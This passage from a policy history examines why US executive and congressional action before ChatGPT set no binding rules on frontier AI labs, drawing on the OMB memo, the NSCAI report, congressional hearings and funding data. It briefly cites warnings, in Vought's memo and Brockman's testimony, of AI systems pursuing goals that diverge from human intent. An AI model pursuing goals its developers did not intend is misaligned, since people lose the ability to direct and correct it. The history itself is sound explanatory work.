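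An executive order can bind companies when a statute gives the president that power. President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers of the largest models. The same law was in force in 2019. Lawyers dispute how far it extends, but the Trump administration did not try to apply it to AI labs.

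### The budget office's memo, read as a lab would have read it

The 2019 order gave the Office of Management and Budget 180 days to advise agencies on regulating AI in the private sector. The office reviews major federal regulations, so regulators take its advice seriously. It published a draft in January 2020. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the final memo, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, 645 days after the order. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) set out ten principles for agencies and gave technical advice on writing rules.

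OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 by then. If the office had met its deadline and the memo had been in force throughout 2020, what would it have required of a lab training a model of that size?

Vought addressed the memo to the heads of federal departments and agencies, including the independent regulators. It could affect a lab only if one of them acted.

GPT-3 may also have fallen outside the memo's main subject. The memo adopts a 2018 statute's broad definition of AI, which would cover almost any neural network, but then "focuses on 'narrow' (also known as 'weak') AI", meaning systems that learn to perform specialised or domain-specific tasks. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on text about nearly everything, and it was hardly specialised in what it could do, although a lawyer could have argued that it was narrow because all it did was predict text.

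The lab would not have had to notify anyone before training. In his memo, Vought asked each agency with regulatory powers to list the statutes that allowed it to make rules specifically about AI applications, and the information it already collected from companies about them. The memo inventoried existing powers and could not grant new ones, so an agency with no authority over language models would have left the form blank and still had none.

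The lab could also have made the model any size. Vought warned that rigid rules prescribing technical specifications would "in most cases be impractical and ineffective", because AI was changing so fast. A cap on parameters or training compute would have been such a rule. Vought treated the pacing problem as a reason not to write a rule, whereas scholars usually cite it to explain why a rule came too late.

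In the budget office's 2020 guidance, Vought encouraged testing but did not require it. He wrote that agencies "should" promote safe and secure systems and encourage developers to think about safety during design and operation. In an appendix, he warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, there is a risk that its pursuit of its defined goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". This is the central worry of AI alignment researchers, who try to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. For high-risk applications, Vought told agencies to consider measures such as back-up systems and ways to control a system's capabilities when it fails. But he also told them to use a tiered approach, which included the option not to regulate.

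Vought accepted that agencies might sometimes require disclosure, for example so that people would know when they were dealing with AI, but he wanted them first to examine whether existing law was enough. The disclosures he had in mind would explain how an application worked or affected its users, which is different from reporting confidentially to the government on a training run.

The lab could have released the model whenever it liked. Vought used his strongest wording to protect developers, telling agencies that they must not "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" by regulation or other means. Because this covers informal steps, an official who wanted to ask OpenAI to wait would have had to consider whether the request would needlessly hamper innovation.

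The lab would therefore not have had to do anything. A hospital or carmaker that built a product on the lab's model might have been subject to existing safety rules, with or without the memo.

Vought approved of narrow, evidence-based rules aimed at "specific and identifiable risks". For large language models, that condition was very hard to meet in 2020. OpenAI had looked for misuse of GPT-2 and reported no strong evidence of it, and an agency would have known less than OpenAI did. Regulators needed evidence of harm before they could act, even though the technology was at the early stage Collingridge described, when harms are hard to predict. Nobody had a duty to give regulators that evidence.

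The memo did influence some regulators. In January 2020, days after the draft came out, Feldman (2020), a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, wrote to the commission's acting chairman and cited the memo's advice against holding AI to an impossibly high standard. In *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, Brookings praised the final version's reasonable scope and nuanced understanding of AI but worried about its long-term effect on regulation.

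Agencies had until 17 May 2021 to submit their plans, by which time a new president was in office. The law firm Wiley pointed out the awkward timing in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition to a New Administration*, and described the guidance's approach as "relatively light touch". Researchers at Stanford University found in late 2022 that most agencies had never published a plan.

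### The National Security Commission's final report, March 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and national defence. NSCAI's legal mandate included competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, military risks and ethics, according to the *Preface* to its final report. Its fifteen members could only make recommendations. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

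The commission had noticed large language models. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of NSCAI's report, cites the GPT-3 paper for systems whose text was "almost indistinguishable from human prose", and adds that few people would have predicted this five years earlier. A draft that NSCAI circulated in January 2021 also mentions models writing code from verbal descriptions. Yet the draft puts breakthroughs in more general AI "decades away and in no way guaranteed", much as the Council had done in 2016. For the companies trying to build more general AI, the draft cites two popular web articles listing them, though Google's former chief led the commission and it could presumably have asked the labs.

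NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* is the clearest federal statement before ChatGPT that private companies were deciding AI's direction. It says "Commercial agendas are dictating the future of AI" and warns that smaller firms and most universities could no longer afford the most advanced work.

They mostly recommended more spending. They wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, along with a new technology foundation, three times as many national research institutes, and shared computing and data for researchers outside the big companies. They also asked private firms to put $1 billion over five years into a nonprofit for AI research and training. Congress and the president could have used this much money to create some competition for the labs, but CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* put non-defence spending at roughly $3.3 billion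 in fiscal 2025, a fifth of the target for that year. None of these proposals would have required OpenAI to report a training run or delay a release.

The commission did propose stricter safeguards for the government's own AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) described recommendations that would require federal agencies to protect privacy and civil rights when they use AI, and told clients that this part of the report might eventually affect oversight of private companies too.

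In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger on the statesman's version of Collingridge's dilemma: "When your knowledge is greatest, the scope for action has often disappeared." They concluded that the country had to act before it knew enough, chiefly by accelerating American AI and defending against hostile uses of it. The same dilemma could equally have justified disclosure rules while there were still few labs. The commission's mandate, which came from a defence act and listed competitiveness first among its topics, largely explains why it did not call for such rules.

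The commission's membership may also explain some of this. Defense One (2021) reported that Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business were all represented. Asked about bias, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said the commission had consulted academics and civil society, and that he had abstained from work on recommendations about relations with the private sector. Companies that sold computing to AI developers or built models themselves held four of the fifteen seats, which is a lot. But defence officials worried about China would probably have asked for research money anyway, so the membership is weak evidence that companies kept rules out of the report.

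The defence act for fiscal 2021 adopted several of the commission's recommendations. It also contained the National AI Initiative Act, under which NIST wrote its risk framework.

### NIST's drafts and the Blueprint, 2022

The last two texts, NIST's drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework from March and August 2022, matched the way developers work more closely than the others did. NIST finished the framework in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The drafts describe four activities: assigning responsibility for risks within an organisation, identifying those risks in context, measuring them, and deciding what to do about them. A lab that followed this advice would have documented a model's intended uses and limits, tested it before release and monitored it afterwards.

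NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use and left each organisation to decide how much risk it would accept. OpenAI could have followed the drafts and still released ChatGPT on the same day. The drafts also covered AI systems of every kind, from credit scoring to robots, without separate guidance for large general-purpose models. NIST did not publish a companion document on generative AI until July 2024.

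The White House science office released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT. It has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Under the first principle, developers should test systems before deployment and be prepared not to deploy them at all. If that had been law, it would have applied directly to the release of a model like GPT-2. But the office labelled the Blueprint non-binding and said it was not government policy.

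The Blueprint was meant for automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, and most of its examples are uses such as hiring software, tenant screening and predictive policing. This is relevant to the displacement explanation because the White House gave these subjects the attention that frontier models lacked. But over a year of work and 73 pages, it produced no binding rule for them either. Three days after the Blueprint was published, the Commerce Department issued legally binding export controls on advanced chips for China.

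| Document | Whom it bound | General or frontier systems | How developers build models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama report (October 2016) | Nobody | Discussed general AI and judged it decades away | Asked industry for voluntary updates on progress |
| Executive Order 13859 (February 2019) | Federal agencies | No mention | Ordered a plan for technical standards |
| M-21-06 (November 2020) | Federal agencies | Focused on narrow AI, with a passage on AI goals diverging from human intent | Discouraged rules on technical design |
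| NSCAI final report (March 2021) | Nobody | Cited GPT-3 and discussed more general AI | Proposed research money and shared computing |
| NIST framework drafts (March and August 2022) | Nobody | No separate guidance | Described voluntary testing and documentation |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) | Nobody | No separate guidance | Recommended testing before deployment |

### What the documents leave out

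These texts are strong evidence that the White House placed no binding rule on the labs' training or releases. A federal agency has to publish any general duty it imposes on companies, apart from some national-security orders, so people would have noticed such a rule.

The public texts are much weaker evidence about informal pressure. An official who phones a lab to ask for a delay rarely writes a memo about it, and the lab may have its own reasons to keep quiet. If companies responded to the Council's 2016 request for updates from industry, they would have done so in private conversations. OpenAI talked to policymakers while it was deciding how to release GPT-2, but the public texts contain no record of what the policymakers said.

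The public record also leaves out classified work. The 2019 order called for an action plan to protect America's advantage in AI from foreign rivals, due within 120 days and "classified in full or in part, as appropriate". Judging by the order's description, the plan was more likely to concern espionage and foreign takeovers than what American labs should train. Officials working on those problems would still have had reason to visit the labs, and perhaps to learn a good deal about them. NSCAI also kept classified material out of its proceedings, which were otherwise very open.

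The wording also doesn't show what officials privately believed. Hibbard suspected that the people who wrote the 2016 report knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence, but the text doesn't rule it out. The 2020 memo's focus on narrow AI is just as ambiguous. Vought's staff may have thought general AI was too remote to address, or they may have wanted a subject that regulators could handle. Perhaps nobody in the budget office had read the GPT-3 paper.

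## What Congress did, counted in bills, hearings and mentions

Congress could have imposed a duty on private companies and a penalty for violating it, which the White House's documents did not do. Its members showed more interest in AI before ChatGPT than their reputation suggests. They introduced well over a hundred AI bills in 2021 alone, and OpenAI staff testified before them at least five times between 2016 and 2019.

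### The counts

The usual figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, a yearly statistical report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its researchers search legislative records for the words "artificial intelligence" and count the results. By their count, members of Congress proposed one AI-related bill in 2015, 134 in 2021 and 88 in 2022. Three became law each year from 2018 to 2021, and nine did in 2022.

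The passage rate for AI bills was 2.2% in 2021 (3 of 134) and 10.2% in 2022 (9 of 88). Much of the increase probably came from the legislative calendar rather than a change in attitude, because a bill stays alive for the full two years of a Congress and many pass near the end. Senators introduced the AI Training Act in 2021, for example, and it became law in 2022. Over the two years together, 12 of 222 AI bills passed, or 5.4%. That rate was not unusually low, since Congress passes only a few percent of all bills. AI bills were also a small part of the total, making up little more than 1% of the roughly ten thousand bills introduced in 2021.

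The United States ranks differently in international comparisons depending on what is counted. Between 2016 and 2022 it passed 22 laws that mention AI, the most of the 127 countries in the study. China passed three. Passing the most laws did not make the United States the strictest regulator of AI. When Stanford HAI counted mentions of AI in the proceedings of 81 legislatures in 2022, the United States came fourth with 138, behind Spain (273), Canada (211) and the United Kingdom (146). These totals are not adjusted for how long each legislature sits or how fully it publishes what members say, so Spain's lead is weak evidence that its legislators cared more about AI.

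The committee figures are more informative, because they show that most of the interest was in committees that fund or supervise the government. House and Senate committees write reports to explain bills, spending and investigations. In the Congress of 2021–22, these reports mentioned AI 73 times, after a sharp rise that began in 2017–18. The two appropriations committees, which decide what agencies may spend, accounted for 23. The House science committee had nine, and the Senate committee that oversees government operations had eight. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection and much of technology regulation, had one.

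Jack Clark of Anthropic was one of the Index's co-directors, according to Stanford HAI. He had earlier worked for OpenAI and asked Congress to fund more measurement of AI. His involvement is little reason to distrust the totals, because anyone can repeat a keyword search.

### What a keyword search finds and misses

The search picks up laws that have almost nothing to do with AI policy. Stanford HAI's state examples include California's 2022 budget, which gave $1.3 million to a university childcare centre, partly for an "artificial intelligence mixed-reality classroom". Another is a Maryland conservation law that ordered a study of whether AI and other digital tools could help restore Chesapeake Bay.

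The search also gives a large law the same weight as a small one. Stanford HAI warns that its totals may be too low because a large bill, such as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, can contain several smaller ones about AI. The defence act for fiscal 2019 counts the same as a law about training federal purchasing staff. But the defence act created NSCAI, and it included the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the Commerce Department the permanent authority that it used for the chip controls of October 2022.

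Other bills that might have affected AI used different words, such as "algorithm" or "automated decision system". When reporters began writing in early 2023 that Congress was behind on AI, members already had dozens of proposals relevant to generative AI, including landmark bills from 2021–22, according to Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*. *Federal AI Legislation*, a study from George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, searched the bills of the 2021–22 Congress for those that dealt with market power and opacity, discrimination, the disclosure of personal information, manipulation and harmful content.

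The correction is fair, since a chatbot can cause all of these problems, but a bill can be relevant to generative AI without affecting what a lab trains or when it releases a model. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act is probably the best test of this. The Energy and Commerce Committee, whose reports mentioned AI once, approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. The bill would have made companies evaluate certain algorithms before using them, which was much closer to a binding rule on developers than anything in the White House documents. But this duty applied to algorithms built to help with consequential decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing or credit. OpenAI built GPT-3 to predict text, and could have trained a larger successor without having to do this evaluation.

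### What the enacted laws required

The main AI laws of the period dealt with research, coordination among agencies, or the government's own use of AI. The table includes the Advancing American AI Act, which members drafted well before ChatGPT's release but which passed three weeks after it.

| Law | Research | Coordination | Government's own use | Duties on private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
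| Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act (December 2020) | Studies of fake images, audio and video | None | None | None |
| AI in Government Act (December 2020) | None | Guidance from the budget office to agencies | A centre to help agencies adopt AI | None |
| National AI Initiative Act (January 2021) | Research institutes, grants and work on standards | A White House office, an agency committee and outside advisers | None | None |
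| AI Training Act (October 2022) | None | None | Training for staff who buy technology | None |
| Advancing American AI Act (December 2022) | None | None | Lists of the AI that agencies use, and pilot projects | None directly, but the budget office had to work out contract terms |

The first of these laws is the only one specifically about generative models. It directed the National Science Foundation and NIST to support research on detecting fakes made with generative adversarial networks, a technique from 2014 that was behind many early deepfakes. It did not restrict anyone who made the models.

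The National AI Initiative Act is the most substantial of the five. Congress specified that NIST's risk framework be voluntary, so NIST could not have made it binding.

The AI Training Act came into force six weeks before ChatGPT appeared. According to Stanford HAI's summary, it required the budget office to set up a programme to teach federal purchasing staff about the capabilities and risks of AI. The training might have helped an agency write better conditions into a contract with a lab, but the act gave no agency power over a lab that did not sell to the government.

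The executive branch could be slow to carry out these laws. The AI in Government Act gave the Office of Management and Budget 270 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, but the office issued it in March 2024, about two and a half years late.

IDDP's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023) notes that Congress has long written bills telling agencies to form task forces and write reports, although the president can usually set up such bodies without Congress. The capacity explanation predicted laws like these, since legislators who know little about a technology can still order a study of it. But legislators who understood language models perfectly and favored light regulation could have passed the same five laws. The laws are clearer evidence against the idea that other AI topics crowded out frontier models, because they set no binding rules for private companies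 on bias or facial recognition either.

Some states went further on facial recognition. In 2022 Alabama barred its police from arresting anyone based solely on a facial-recognition match. The rule limited how police could use the technology but placed no restrictions on its developers.

### Greg Brockman in the Senate, November 2016

On 30 November 2016, six years to the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its co-founder Greg Brockman testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from Cruz's office, describes the hearing as the first in Congress solely about AI. The word "solely" matters because the Joint Economic Committee's *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016) had covered some of the same ground that May.

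OpenAI was a year old and still a nonprofit when Brockman told the senators, in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, that AI was moving from narrow systems to general ones that could perform many tasks and improvise. He wanted more AI academics, more people from fields such as law, agriculture and philosophy, and more federal money for basic research. He cited an estimate that the best level of research spending for society was two to four times the actual level.

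His second group of requests was about measurement. He asked the government to hold contests that tested AI in realistic conditions, monitor the whole field and forecast its progress. He endorsed the Obama report's recommendation that officials meet companies to track milestones, and said the meetings could help OpenAI learn what to monitor in its own work for the government's benefit. He offered to share information but did not ask Congress to require anyone to do so.

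The other witnesses, from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, made similar requests. The panel wanted more research funding, more computing students and more work on security, safety and ethics, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). Senator Bill Nelson of Florida worried about jobs. Inverse reported that he asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?"

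The senators had no reason to think that general AI was close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled in his 2025 Senate testimony that Brockman had put it between 10 and 100 years away, a range that would have been compatible with almost any policy. Altman was speaking nearly nine years later, and Brockman's written statement doesn't include the estimate, so Brockman presumably gave it in discussion.

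### Export controls and privacy, April 2018

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to a House subcommittee on 18 April 2018, at the last of three hearings on AI that year (House Oversight Committee, *Game Changers*, 2018). Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led the series, and Hurd promised a public summary of what they had learned.

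In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) made three groups of requests. The first was for shared ethical norms. Clark thought the technology was changing too fast for existing regulatory tools, and that researchers who agreed on good conduct could later supply "templates for law". He hoped this would avoid the need for "reactive regulation". The second was for talent, mainly through more funded doctoral places, including for foreign students, and retraining for workers. The third was for measurement. He suggested giving one agency, perhaps NIST, the main responsibility for measuring AI for the government, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's former advisory agency.

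The hearing took place a week after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Kelly spent her first round of questions on privacy and much of her second on jobs. Hurd asked who in government should lead on AI, how to detect bias, what the rules of ethical AI should be, and whether anyone should use algorithms to predict crime.

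Hurd also asked Terah Lyons about the next technical milestone. Lyons had worked on the Obama report and now ran the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies. She said researchers were looking towards systems that could do more general tasks. Hurd asked whether this would take nine months, a decade or twenty years, and Lyons answered, "Probably decades." OpenAI published GPT-3 about two years later.

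Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked the most important question. He said the United States had put strict export controls on satellites and nuclear technology but not on AI, and asked whether the Commerce Department needed new authority. Clark called this a question of "existential importance" but thought such controls did not really apply to AI, because it ran on consumer hardware, existed as software and used mathematics that people could learn in high school. He thought countries would have to develop norms instead.

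Clark was talking mainly about software, and he was right about much of AI in 2018, but he did not mention that the largest experiments had started to need equipment that consumers do not own. Ten weeks later, his colleague Brockman told another House hearing that a recent OpenAI result had required about 10,000 machines, and that universities could hardly get access to so much computing. Nobody at either hearing connected the two points. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act that August, and four years later the Commerce Department used the act's powers to control exports of chips rather than algorithms.

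Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard, sat on the same panel as Clark. He told members that AI depended on data, computing power and algorithms, and that policymakers most needed to understand data. Only the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3 later persuaded him that computing power mattered most. This is good evidence for the timing explanation, because even one of the best-informed witnesses in 2018 would have pointed Congress towards controlling data rather than computing power.

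Issa also suggested limiting the legal liability of companies that followed agreed best practices. Buchanan objected that existing practices were far from good enough to deserve that protection. The industry's witness, Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association, recommended "light touch regulation". But he also said that fear of government action sometimes makes companies act, which suggests that a credible threat of rules might have had some effect without a law.

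### Brockman's warning about computing power, June 2018

The frankest discussion of frontier AI took place on 26 June 2018 before two subcommittees of the House science committee. The committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), shows that chairwoman Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, opened by saying that AGI was decades away. She quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI is a risk to civilisation, then said that her constituents had "less existential" concerns, such as privacy, cybersecurity and jobs. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, also thought AGI unlikely "for decades if at all".

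Brockman had come to argue that AGI might arrive sooner. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Ordinary improvement in chips would have produced about a 12-fold increase. He expected the trend to continue for another five years, and said nobody could confidently rule out that this much compute, with better algorithms, would be enough for AGI. He warned of machines pursuing goals badly specified by their operators, people subverting the systems, and an economy growing out of control.

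The forecast was too high. GPT-3, two years later, used no more than a few times the compute of the largest run in OpenAI's 2018 study, while the trend implied more than a hundredfold increase. Members who discounted the numbers would have been partly right. Brockman also made the more modest claim that the field was "in a fog" and that confident predictions in either direction were a mistake. That claim has held up much better than Comstock's assurance or Brockman's own curve.

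Brockman also mentioned, in one sentence, a neural network that had learned by reading 7,000 books. The description matches the first GPT, which OpenAI had published two weeks earlier. No member asked about it, which is understandable because Brockman himself spent more time on a system that played the video game Dota 2.

Twelve members asked questions, and at least half of them asked about jobs, skills or education. Several were well prepared. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked why Brockman and the Government Accountability Office disagreed about AGI. Marc Veasey of Texas asked how seriously to take the worst predictions. Bill Foster, a physicist from Illinois, had used neural networks in the 1990s and had tried Google's machine-learning software during a government shutdown. He thought growth in computing power alone would bring a large advance, and he asked whether anyone on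 the panel believed Congress had enough technical expertise for such issues.

In one of two exchanges that came close to addressing the labs' own decisions, Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether government needed a new agency for AI. Brockman said it did not, and that existing bodies such as NIST could measure progress, build test environments and run competitions. This gives some support to the interests explanation, since a frontier lab advised against a new agency. But McNerney was asking an open question, so there was no proposal for a company to defeat.

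In the second exchange, Debbie Lesko, an Arizona Republican, asked who was protecting American AI from spying and theft. Brockman replied that AI researchers normally published their work, but would have to consider what to keep private as systems became more powerful. At the moment, he said, that was "kind of up to each company". Lesko thanked him and gave up the rest of her time. Less than eight months later, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and decided on its own to withhold the full model.

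### Deepfakes and ethics, June 2019

Clark returned to the House twice in June 2019, when OpenAI was partway through the staged release of GPT-2.

The first hearing, on 13 June, was about deepfakes. PBS NewsHour's *'Deepfakes,' manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019) reported that a fake video of Zuckerberg had spread on Instagram the day before. Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, traced his concern to the 2016 election, when he had feared that Russia would mix forged documents with the real ones it had stolen (*National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Manipulated Media and "Deepfakes"*, 2019). According to Good Morning America (2019), the remedies under discussion included software to detect forgeries and legal penalties for the people who made them. Both would apply only after someone had built and released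 the tool.

On 26 June Clark testified at a House science committee hearing on the social and ethical implications of AI. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019) described OpenAI as a company "seeking to build general-purpose AI systems". Another witness was Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, known for showing that commercial facial-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Artificial Intelligence* (House Science Committee, 2019) includes a nonbinding resolution supporting ethical guidelines for AI, submitted by Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat.

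These hearings fit the displacement explanation better than the laws do. Congress invited OpenAI to talk about forged videos and about ethics in general while the lab was deciding how to release GPT-2, the most public decision a lab had yet made about releasing a model. Both subjects were reasonable. Deepfakes were already harming people, and the release decision was closely related to the first hearing because GPT-2 could write convincing false news.

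### Where the attention went

Congress was paying attention to AI, contrary to a common claim. Its members were holding hearings on AI by 2016, proposed 134 AI bills in 2021, and heard a frontier lab say in public that AGI might come sooner than expected. They were interested in AI's effects on their voters and on the country's position in the world, but took little interest in how the labs made their decisions. In the two hearings of 2018, no member asked OpenAI what it planned to train next, how it would pay for the training, or what would make it delay a release.

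Interest in AI rose for six years without producing a binding rule for developers, so more interest of the same kind would probably not have produced one either. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 181 bills in 2023, more than double the 2022 total, but that count has the same weakness as the earlier ones.

OpenAI's requests partly explain why Congress had little influence on frontier AI. Between 2016 and 2018 its witnesses asked for research money, students, contests, shared norms, better measurement and more conversation. Congress could have granted all of it without changing the size or release date of any model. Members looking for other ideas would have had to get them from someone other than OpenAI, and the other witnesses on these panels mostly wanted similar things.

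The request for measurement had the most potential, but Congress only partly met it. The National AI Initiative Act funded work on standards and tests, but made no agency responsible for tracking what the largest models could do. Congress also never required the labs to report their training runs, and timing does not explain why. Brockman had told members how fast those runs were growing, so at least some of them had heard of a number the government could have asked for.

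## Who paid for frontier AI

OpenAI's witnesses asked Congress for more research money, but OpenAI did not depend on it, because donors and later Microsoft paid for its models. Ben Buchanan thinks private funding is a large part of why Washington had so little influence over AI. He said on the podcast Practical AI that AI is the first revolutionary technology in about a century to come from the private sector. The government had paid for the early development of nuclear weapons, jet aircraft, satellites and GPS, usually for military reasons. It had also paid for AI from the 1960s to the 1980s but, by Buchanan's account, had largely stopped by the 1990s. After 2012, companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic led AI's development, and officials lacked the knowledge and control that come with funding a technology.

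His comparison with earlier technologies is loose. On ChinaTalk he called AI "probably the first one since the railroad", but Congress gave the western railroads land and loans, and the telephone company AT&T largely paid for the transistor, which its research arm, Bell Labs, invented in 1947. The more important claims are that the government stopped paying for AI and that it lost influence as a result.

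### Federal money from 1956 to the 1990s

The Rockefeller Foundation, a private funder, gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. Of the workshop's four organisers, one worked at Bell Labs and another at IBM. But the Air Force had already paid for nearly all the work on a program that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell presented there, which proved theorems in logic. IBM lost interest in AI around 1960, and DARPA was the main funder from 1962.

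DARPA at first asked for little in return for its funding. About a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, went to AI with few specific objectives. For ten to fifteen years the leading researchers could mostly choose their own problems.

That changed after 1969, when DARPA gave AI its own budget line and began asking for interim reports and tangible results. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment the same year. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical review of AI for his country's research council. The review led the Pentagon to set up a panel on DARPA's programme. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, builder of the well-known robot Shakey. DARPA also ended a project on speech understanding, even though one of its former officials thought the project had met its main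 objectives.

The largest effort came in 1983, when DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on Strategic Computing, a programme to build an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a battle-management system for the Navy. About 60% of the money went to industry. Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The contractors struggled to meet their targets, and the market collapsed for the specialised computers that many AI programs ran on.

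DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, then fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But the agency was also spending about $60 million a year on an applied programme in intelligent systems and software, and the National Research Council credits DARPA with most of the country's support for AI "through the 1990s". The government did give up its most ambitious programme, as Buchanan says, but it kept funding AI research.

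Federal spending on AI grew over the longer run. The 1988 figure of $274 million is worth roughly $680 million in 2022 prices, and civilian agencies alone allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in fiscal 2022. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the government was almost certainly spending more on AI than in the supposed golden age. Its share fell because companies were spending far more.

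Public money also helped fund the ideas and researchers that the labs relied on. According to the National Research Council, federal agencies had long provided the vast majority of research funds for computing at American universities. The image-recognition program that revived the field in 2012 came from the University of Toronto, a public university in Canada. Google hired its three creators within months, including Ilya Sutskever, who later became OpenAI's research director. Buchanan's claim is therefore too strong for AI as a field, but it fits the frontier models of 2015 to 2022 well.

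### Public and private money, 2017 to 2022

Estimates of federal AI spending vary enormously with the definition used. For fiscal 2022, the Pentagon counted $874 million in its request for unclassified AI research and development. Bloomberg Government searched the same budget for AI keywords and got $10 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*. The larger figure may include all the staff and equipment costs of a cyber-defence project that uses some AI. The report also gives two different totals, $9.26 billion and $5.9 billion, for the 500 defence programmes that the search found for 2021. Ray Perrault, a co-director of the index, told IEEE Spectrum that the government figures were hard to obtain.

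Figures for the civilian research budget are more reliable. Stanford HAI puts it at $1.11 billion in fiscal 2019 and $1.73 billion in 2022, an increase of 56%. Counting from 2018, when the figure was $0.56 billion, would overstate the growth as a tripling. The 2018 figure leaves out AI work inside broader programmes because agencies had no data on it for that year. Officials first put the 2021 budget at $1.53 billion and later at $1.75 billion, so spending in 2022 either rose by 13% or fell slightly.

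DARPA announced its own campaign, AI Next, in September 2018 and planned to spend more than $2 billion on it over about five years, or around $400 million a year. This was a large sum, but most of it funded a different approach from OpenAI's. DARPA regarded machine learning from large amounts of data as a "second wave" with severe limits, and wanted a third wave of systems that could reason about context. According to Defense Media Network, for example, it paid for research on programs that could explain their decisions. OpenAI was betting that it could get much further by making second-wave systems bigger.

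Federal AI contracts are a separate category, because an agency that buys an AI product is usually not paying anyone to train a frontier model. The usual totals, $2.7 billion in 2021 and $3.3 billion in 2022, come from the data company Govini and include grants as well as contracts. Stanford HAI shows that grants made up 35% of the 2022 total. Some of them probably also appear in the research budgets, so adding the two series would count that money twice. Bloomberg Government, which used keywords to identify AI contracts, found only $1.79 billion of them in 2021. The biggest that year included $70 million for vehicle prototypes, $37 million for surveillance towers and $20 million for tools to assess burns.

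In Govini's breakdown by technology, natural language processing, the category closest to GPT-3, received $0.17 billion in 2022, or about 5% of the total. Its funding had fallen by 19% from the previous year, shortly before ChatGPT was released.

Private AI investment in the United States was $47.4 billion in 2022, compared with $3.3 billion of federal contracts, according to MeriTalk. That comparison is a little unfair to the government, because very little of the private money was for frontier models. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022 and about 30 times as much as in 2019, according to Stanford HAI. That implies about $2.8 billion in 2022, or roughly 3% of the worldwide total of $91.9 billion reported in Stanford HAI's *The Economy*. These figures cover investment in young companies, so they exclude what Google spent on its own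 researchers and on DeepMind.

| Category | Earlier figure | 2022 | What the money mostly paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal AI research | $1.11 billion (2019) | $1.73 billion | University and agency research of many kinds |
| Pentagon AI research, its own count of requests | $0.93 billion (2020) | $0.87 billion | Military prototypes and research, excluding classified work |
| Federal AI contracts and grants | $1.29 billion (2017) | $3.28 billion | Products and services for agencies, and some research |
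| Private AI investment, worldwide | About $125 billion (2021) | $91.9 billion | Young companies using AI in every industry |
| Private investment in generative AI | About $0.8 billion (2019) | About $2.8 billion | Companies building or using generative models |
| OpenAI's projected spending | | About $0.5 billion | Computing, data and staff at one lab |

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, nearly as much as that year's AI research budget for all the federal civilian agencies combined. OpenAI spent the money over several years, but it all went to one lab with a single plan, while the agencies divided theirs among medicine, weather, farming and many other fields.

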